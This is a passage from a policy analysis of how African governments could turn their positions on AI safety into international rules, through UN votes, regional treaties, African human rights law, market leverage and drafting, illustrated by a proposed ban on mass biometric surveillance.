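Chatbots that manipulate children would be harder to prohibit, because a ban on deliberately influencing children would cover a tutor that encourages a pupil to finish her homework as well as a companion app that makes her feel guilty for logging off. Drafters could instead forbid specific acts, such as encouraging a child to hurt herself or to hide a conversation from her parents. A precise ban like this would be more valuable than a commitment to protect children from harm, which would be as general as the other texts of 2026, especially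 if Kenya put the same words into its own law.

### The Paris Call

President Emmanuel Macron of France hosted about 50 political leaders, company heads and researchers on 9 November, many of them by video. The meeting produced the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists six governments that signed that day: Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway. It also lists ten companies and four civil society organisations. None of those listed is African.

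One African government took part in the meeting. ABC Color's *Macron reúne a gobiernos y empresas tecnológicas* (2026), which cites the French presidency, lists Sierra Leone, but not Kenya or South Africa, among the countries whose leaders joined. Sierra Leone did not sign the declaration that day, and neither did Japan or Britain, which also took part. It is unclear whether Sierra Leone declined or needed more time, and the declaration remains open to others.

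*AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign, although Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent joined for the United States. Meta's absence from the signatories matters particularly in Kenya, where the company faces several lawsuits.

The companies that signed, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Mistral, promised to publish the capabilities and known risks of their advanced models, let qualified independent evaluators assess them, and build in ways to shut them down. The shutdown promise comes close to the Global Call's example of a ban on systems that humans cannot switch off. But the promise is voluntary, and it can't work in the same way for the open-weight models that African leaders favour, because a developer can't switch off a copy on someone else's server.

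The French Center for AI Safety, which helps run the Global Call, complained that the declaration is too weak. It contains no shared limits on risk, so each company can still decide when a model is too dangerous to release. The Élysée's text of the declaration, *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026), lists verification among the areas that need immediate results, but the same sentence on the Canadian government's site omits it.

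African countries could benefit without signing. The participants agreed to publish the non-sensitive results of safety evaluations in a common format and collect them in a public repository, which African researchers could use. They also want the network of institutes to help make methods and results accessible to countries in different regions.

Policymakers also promised to clarify who is liable for large-scale harm, including harm that crosses borders, and this commitment could eventually matter more to Africans. If a French company's model helped criminals shut down a Ghanaian hospital network, clear rules might let the hospitals claim compensation in a French court. Governments would still have to write those rules into law, and a threshold for "large-scale" harm could exclude harm to a single clinic.

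### Bridgetown and the end-of-2026 deadline

In November, participants at the UN's AI safety summit in Bridgetown, Barbados, called for talks on a multilateral framework for managing AI risks. Euronews reported that later that month Guterres was still asking governments to develop a framework within a year. That period would end nearly a year after the Global Call's deadline.

In early December, less than four weeks before that deadline, governments had not agreed on red lines. The two autumn declarations also fall short of the treaty the organisers have in mind.

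| What the organisers want | Call for Control (September) | Paris Call (November) |
|---|---|---|
| A clear list of prohibitions | None | No shared risk limits |
| Verification that outsiders can audit | An aim for a possible institution | Independent evaluation, promised voluntarily |
| An independent oversight body | An institution for UN members to explore | A possible mechanism for cooperation on incidents |

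The organisers would also have accepted a General Assembly resolution or a ministerial statement that opened negotiations. The September appeal comes closest. Its signatories include heads of government, who outrank ministers, and they name a possible institution. But they ask UN members to "explore" it and don't commit to negotiations, so even this easier goal was not met.

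## How African positions can become international rules

African states have five main ways to turn a position on AI into an international rule: voting together at the United Nations, writing a regional treaty, applying African human rights law, attaching conditions to what companies want from Africa, and supplying evidence and draft text for negotiations. All five have worked at least partly on other subjects. Png cites historical research showing that developing countries have often been an overlooked source of global norms, but she warns that a forum can admit more of their delegates without giving them more power.

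### Voting as a bloc

To use its votes, the African Group has to agree on a text in New York. One member then submits it to a General Assembly committee and recruits co-sponsors from other regions. The committee votes first, then the full Assembly.

The African Group has 54 of the UN's 193 members. General Assembly resolutions on important questions, such as peace and security, need a two-thirds majority, which would be 129 votes if every member voted for or against. The group would then need 75 more votes. Support from all 33 Latin American and Caribbean states would still leave it 42 short, so it would also need most of Asia. Abstentions lower the number of votes needed, because the Assembly counts only votes for and against. If 30 countries abstained, 109 votes would be enough. Other resolutions need a simple majority, which is at most 97 votes.

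The best recent precedent concerns tax. In November 2023, Nigeria submitted a resolution on behalf of the African Group to start work on a UN tax convention, although rich countries wanted to keep the subject at the OECD, where they have more influence. A UN General Assembly committee adopted it by 125 votes to 48, with 9 abstentions. African states got negotiations started in 2025 despite opposition from the largest economies, but the most important of these, the United States, walked out at the start.

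A UN General Assembly resolution on frontier models would not bind governments, because the UN Charter only lets the Assembly make recommendations to them. In 1959, the Assembly asked France not to test nuclear weapons in the Sahara, and France exploded its first bomb in Algeria three months later. If the Assembly condemned the release of models that can copy themselves, a developer in California could still release one without breaking American law. A treaty based on the resolution would bind only the states that ratified it. A widely accepted norm can eventually become customary international law, but a state that objects to it from the beginning is normally exempt.

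Votes are therefore most useful for starting a negotiation. African states have already voted almost unanimously for talks on autonomous weapons, but the countries that produce these weapons can still block the result.

### A regional treaty

African Union experts draft a regional treaty, and the heads of state adopt it. Governments then sign it and ratify it, usually through their parliaments. The treaty takes effect once a set number of countries have ratified it.

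| Treaty | Subject | Adopted | Ratifications needed | In force |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bamako Convention | Hazardous waste | 1991 | 10 | 1998 |
| Treaty of Pelindaba | Nuclear weapons | 1995 | 28 | 2009 |
| Malabo Convention | Cybersecurity and data protection | 2014 | 15 | 2023 |

The Bamako Convention sets a red line by forbidding its African parties to import hazardous waste from outside the continent for any reason. In 1988, Nigerians discovered that an Italian businessman had dumped thousands of drums of toxic waste in the port of Koko. The global Basel Convention, adopted the next year, allowed such shipments if the importing government consented. African governments thought this too weak and wrote the Bamako Convention in response. Basel's members later adopted a similar ban on exports from rich countries to poorer ones, which took effect in 2019. Others had also wanted such a ban,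 but African states were the first to put one in a treaty.

Joining the convention did not guarantee its enforcement. Côte d'Ivoire was a party in 2006, when a ship chartered by the trading company Trafigura brought toxic waste to Abidjan and a contractor dumped it around the city. The authorities attributed at least 15 deaths to the waste. Still, customs officers can inspect a ship. They could also stop a container of facial recognition cameras, but they could not stop a model that people use over the internet.

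The Treaty of Pelindaba, which keeps nuclear weapons out of Africa, has protocols that bind non-African powers that choose to join them. According to the Nuclear Threat Initiative's page *African Nuclear Weapon Free Zone (ANWFZ) Treaty*, China, France, Britain and Russia have ratified the protocol promising not to test nuclear weapons in the zone. The United States signed it in 1996 but has not yet ratified it.

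An African AI treaty could have a similar protocol committing the United States and China to make their developers test safeguards in African languages. But the US Senate is unlikely to approve it, because it would restrict the country's most valuable companies. The Senate has not even approved the promise not to test nuclear bombs in Africa, which required the nuclear powers to give up very little because they had no plans to test there in 1996.

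Delay is another difficulty. African leaders first declared in Cairo in 1964 that they would not make or acquire nuclear weapons, and van Wyk and Turianskyi (2021) note that the treaty took another 45 years to enter into force. It did so only when Burundi became the 28th state to ratify it, according to the U.S. Senate's *Senate Treaty Document 112-3*.

The Malabo Convention is the precedent closest to AI in subject, and the least encouraging. It already restricts significant decisions based solely on automated processing. But it took nine years to get the only 15 ratifications it needed, and none of them came from Kenya, Nigeria, South Africa or Egypt. If African leaders adopted an AI treaty in 2027, it would take effect in 2036 at that pace. Junck writes that African Union initiatives often stall because member states do too little at home. The drafters of an AI treaty could at least copy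 the Bamako Convention's threshold of ten ratifications, so that slow governments would not hold up willing ones.

### African human rights law

The African Charter on Human and Peoples' Rights binds 54 of the African Union's 55 members, all except Morocco. The African Commission on Human and Peoples' Rights (ACHPR) in Banjul oversees the Charter and can interpret it, hear complaints and examine governments' reports. It can also formulate principles for African legislators to use, according to its *58th and 59th Activity Reports*. A new prohibition would therefore not need a new treaty if the commissioners concluded that a right in the Charter already implied it.

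In a 2015 comment on the right to life, the African Commission on Human and Peoples' Rights (ACHPR) stated that machine autonomy in selecting human targets should be subject to meaningful human control. This made it the first regional intergovernmental human rights body to endorse the concept, according to its *Study on human and peoples’ rights and artificial intelligence* (2025). The ACHPR has since sent its views on military AI to the UN Secretary-General, so its interpretations can reach global talks.

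The study is the Commission's main work on AI. The commissioners decided that they needed one in February 2021, in a resolution on AI and robotics (ACHPR (2021)), and published a draft for comment in April 2025. The draft recommends four steps:

1. A declaration on AI and human rights in civilian life.
2. A declaration on military AI.
3. A model law that national parliaments could adapt.
4. A binding African framework convention on AI and human rights.

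A model law may be the most practical of these. The Commission published one on access to information in 2013. More than a dozen African countries, including Kenya, have since passed laws on that subject, though the model was only one influence. A model AI law could give legislators the short list of prohibitions that Kenya's 2026 bill lacked.

A framework convention sets out general principles and leaves the details to later protocols. In the draft, the ACHPR argues that this would protect people immediately and let governments add rules on subjects such as surveillance as the technology changes. The claim of immediate protection is too optimistic. Governments adopted the UN climate convention, one of the draft's models, in 1992, but its first binding emission targets took effect only in 2005. If the commissioners want red lines, they should put them in the convention and use protocols for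 the conditional rules.

Progress has been slow. ACHPR's *Final Communiqué of the 85th Ordinary Session* (2025) does not list the study among the adopted documents, and neither do the communiqués of the next three ordinary sessions. In July 2026, the commissioners were instead reviewing draft guidelines on information integrity and the duties of technology companies, according to ACHPR (2026). The Commission has eleven part-time members, who also deal with wars and disputed elections.

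The main difficulty is compliance. ACHPR's *Final Communiqué of the 87th Ordinary Session* (2026) shows that only seven states were up to date with the reports they owe every two years. Eighteen had more than three reports overdue, and six had never submitted one. *Intersession Report* (Topsy-Sonoo, 2026), by the Commission's special rapporteur on freedom of expression, lists 15 letters of appeal to governments over about six months, including some about internet shutdowns in Uganda and Gabon. She records three replies, all from Egypt and Algeria, though some letters were only days old. She also wrote to Zambia about the cancelled RightsCon conference, which the government had said needed to fit the country's "national values".

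A lawyer at the May session said that some complaints had stalled for five to ten years (Touray, *Banjul Summit confronts widening abuses across Africa*). Senegal's justice minister said at the opening of the October session in Dakar that protection is incomplete when no one follows up on a recommendation (PressAfrik, *Droits humains*, 2026).

The Commission can also take a state to the African Court on Human and Peoples' Rights, whose judgments are binding. It sued Kenya there in 2012 over the eviction of the Ogiek people from the Mau Forest, and won in 2017. But neither body has authority over a developer in San Francisco. They can hold Kenya responsible for failing to regulate the developer, which helps only if Kenya is able to regulate it. Human rights law is therefore much stronger against deployment risk, where the state is often the user, than against model risk.

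### Market access, purchasing, data and minerals

African governments can also give a company access to something it wants only if it follows a rule. They write the condition into a law or contract, check whether the company meets it, and refuse access if it doesn't. This works only if the company would lose more by leaving than by complying.

A rough calculation shows how much leverage the market gives. Suppose a developer earns $10 billion a year worldwide and its sales are proportional to economic output. Africa produces about 2.5 percent of the world's output, so the developer would earn about $250 million a year there, including about $11 million in Kenya. These estimates are probably too high, because people in richer countries spend a larger share of their income on AI. If a condition cost the developer $20 million a year, it would have reason to leave Kenya but not the whole continent.

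Neither Kenya nor the whole continent could stop a developer from building a more capable model by restricting access to its market, because the model might be worth many billions of dollars. Many useful conditions on how companies treat African users, including tests of a chatbot's refusals in Kiswahili, would cost far less, so even Kenya could probably insist on them.

Companies might withdraw, as Meta threatened to do in Nigeria. If an AI company left, a clinic might lose its assistant while criminals still reached the same model through a virtual private network. Kenya's draft policy would extend its rules to foreign systems, but Kenya would have little bargaining power on its own. Governments can reduce the risk of withdrawal by acting together, perhaps through the digital trade protocol that African leaders adopted for the continent's free trade area in 2024. They can also start with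 a condition that costs companies little and give them time to meet it.

Governments have more leverage as buyers over companies that depend on their business. A maker of police cameras may depend on a few government contracts, so an interior ministry can require it to leave out face matching or let auditors read the search logs. A frontier developer sells mostly to foreign companies and consumers, so it would lose little revenue if one ministry stopped buying.

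Data has worked as leverage in public health. Indonesia stopped sharing samples of the H5N1 bird flu virus in 2007 because foreign companies used them to make vaccines that Indonesians could not afford. In 2011, members of the World Health Organization agreed that manufacturers receiving samples would have to commit to sharing vaccines or other benefits. African institutions could similarly license recordings of Hausa or Amharic only to developers that publish safety results in those languages. But a text or recording is easier to replace than a virus sample, and companies have already collected years of public posts and can pay for more data. Tombe and Kilungu report that Google funds a hub covering more than 40 languages, run by Masakhane, an African language research community.

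Minerals look like African governments' strongest source of leverage, but using them to win an AI treaty would be harder than using them to raise prices. The Democratic Republic of Congo mines more than 70 percent of the world's cobalt. When it suspended exports in February 2025 because prices were too low, the price more than doubled before quotas replaced the ban in October. One African government can therefore disrupt a world market. Scarcity raises prices by itself, but a government seeking an AI treaty would have to give up export income until foreign legislators changed their minds.

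Cobalt also goes mainly into batteries, and China refines most of it, so an embargo would hurt Chinese refiners long before it affected an American AI laboratory. Tantalum is more directly relevant to AI because manufacturers use it in server components. Congo and Rwanda mine more than half of it, but they have been on opposite sides of the war in eastern Congo and are unlikely to run an embargo together.

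The African Observatory on Responsible AI asks for safe working conditions, an end to child labour in the mines, and a fair share of the value that AI creates. These requests are more attainable because buyers can grant them in a supply contract. A red line on AI self-replication would be much harder to include in such a contract because it has nothing to do with the mine.

### Evidence and drafting

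Delegates who arrive with a complete draft often have more influence than their country's size would suggest, because the other delegates then negotiate over that draft's wording. The steps toward a rule are to collect evidence of a harm, draft a clause that addresses it, agree on the clause as a group, and keep the same negotiators in the talks until the end.

The African Group turned its positions into international rules through talks on genetically modified organisms that began in the 1990s. Its members submitted their own full draft, and the Ethiopian scientist Tewolde Berhan Gebre Egziabher spoke for them and for most other developing countries. The talks collapsed in Cartagena, Colombia, in February 1999 because the United States and five other crop exporters objected. Governments adopted the Cartagena Protocol in Montreal a year later, and it took effect in 2003.

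Under the protocol, an exporter needs the importing country's informed agreement before it first ships modified seed for planting, and the importer can refuse even if the science is uncertain. African negotiators did not get everything they wanted, as grain for food and animal feed has a lighter procedure, and rules on liability came only with another agreement in 2010. The United States never joined, but an American company still needs permission to sell modified seed in a country that applies the protocol.

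An AI version could require a developer to send a government its safety results, including those in local languages, before it offers a model there. This would suit hospital software, which a ministry has to approve and buy, but it would fail for open-weight models, which people can download without an importer asking permission.

The Scientific Panel is currently the best opening for African evidence. According to Tombe and Kilungu, eight of its 40 members are African, about the continent's share of the world population. Governments can't instruct their nationals on the Panel, but African researchers can give it better data before its 2027 report. The African Observatory on Responsible AI wants the Panel to assess evidence, including on safety testing, region by region. It also suggests that states submit regional positions to the Global Dialogue.

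Useful evidence would include repeated language tests, records of wrong medical advice, and mobile-money operators' repair times, each of which could support a specific clause.

But governments are not negotiating an AI treaty, so African states have no talks to draft text for. When the African Group submitted its biosafety text in the 1990s, governments had already agreed to negotiate. On AI, African states would probably first have to win a vote to open talks.

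### A ban on mass biometric surveillance

Suppose African campaigners want a rule that bars public authorities, and companies working for them, from using AI to compare the faces or other bodily features of everyone passing a public camera with a database. The police could still compare one suspect's photograph with a list of wanted people, but they could not scan a crowd even to find a missing child, because that exception would let them keep the entire system running.

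At least eleven of the African governments that would have to vote for this rule have already paid for public camera networks. The table shows how their votes would affect a two-thirds majority on a treaty text, assuming all 193 UN members attend and no other country abstains.

| Position of the eleven | Votes needed | African votes in favour | Votes needed from the other 139 states |
|---|---|---|---|
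| In favour | 129 | 54 | 75 |
| Abstaining | 122 | 43 | 79 |
| Against | 129 | 43 | 86 |

Losing the eleven would make the vote harder to win, but the ban could still pass. The larger danger is that a government with cameras could weaken the ban instead of voting against it, by inserting the word "unlawful" before "surveillance", as in the African Union's AI strategy. The Assembly might well adopt that version by a large majority, and it would not require the police to switch off any of their systems.

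A regional treaty would let willing governments go first. Ten of them could copy the Bamako Convention and ban both the import and the use of crowd-scanning systems. Governments with few cameras would give up little, and a ban is easier to accept before they have spent money on the systems. Governments that may soon lose power also have a selfish reason to join, because their successors could use such a system to track them. Voters in Botswana, Malawi and Senegal have all removed a ruling party or its candidate since 2024. Presidents who never expect to lose don't have this reason to join, so the treaty would probably not cover the countries where people need it most.

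Human rights law is more promising because the commissioners don't need those presidents' votes. In its 2019 declaration on freedom of expression, the Commission told states not to engage in indiscriminate and untargeted collection of people's communications. This is very close to a red line, and the commissioners could extend it to images of people's faces. Their 2023 resolution on surveillance is weaker because it allows surveillance under certain conditions. According to CIPESA's *Africa Commission Resolution A Boon For Fight Against Unlawful Surveillance* (2024), it urges states to require a judge's prior approval and independent oversight.

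The legal basis for the ban needs some development, because the African Charter has no explicit right to privacy. The draft AI study has chapters on dignity, assembly and movement but none on privacy. The International Center for Not-for-Profit Law (ICNL) and several African organisations have asked the Commission to address privacy directly. The commissioners could also base the ban on freedom of assembly, since people may stay away from a march if they know the police can identify everyone there.

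Governments could still put pressure on the Commission. African heads of state elect its members, and the African Union's ministers authorise publication of its activity reports. In 2018, the Commission withdrew observer status from a lesbian rights organisation after the ministers demanded it. Eleven governments with expensive camera networks might apply similar pressure.

Conditions on purchasing face the same conflict of interest, because an interior ministry will not refuse to buy what it wants. But a parliament can strike the cameras from the budget, and a development bank can exclude crowd-scanning systems from its loans. A supplier's usual threat to leave the country would give it no leverage here, because its departure would achieve what the ban was meant to achieve. Chinese state banks could still finance the cameras, though a parliament that has to approve foreign loans could reject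 that financing too.

The Scientific Panel could assess whether the cameras reduce crime and how often the software misidentifies African faces. That evidence could help persuade governments that bought the cameras for ordinary policing, because a finance minister might stop paying for a system that doesn't work. It would have no effect on a ruler who bought the cameras to watch the opposition, and more accurate software would make that surveillance more harmful.

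Campaigners should therefore start with the Commission and the courts, where governments that use the cameras have no vote, and recruit states with few cameras for a treaty. They should go to the General Assembly last, once they have a precise text that other governments would find harder to weaken.

Kenya is a good place to begin because its government reports to the Commission and its judges have stopped biometric projects before. The Commission adopted its latest conclusions on Kenya in July 2026. Complainants normally have to try their national courts before they go to the Commission. A ruling against scanning crowds from the High Court in Nairobi would bind only Kenya, but it could come years before a decision from the Commission, and lawyers elsewhere in Africa could cite it.
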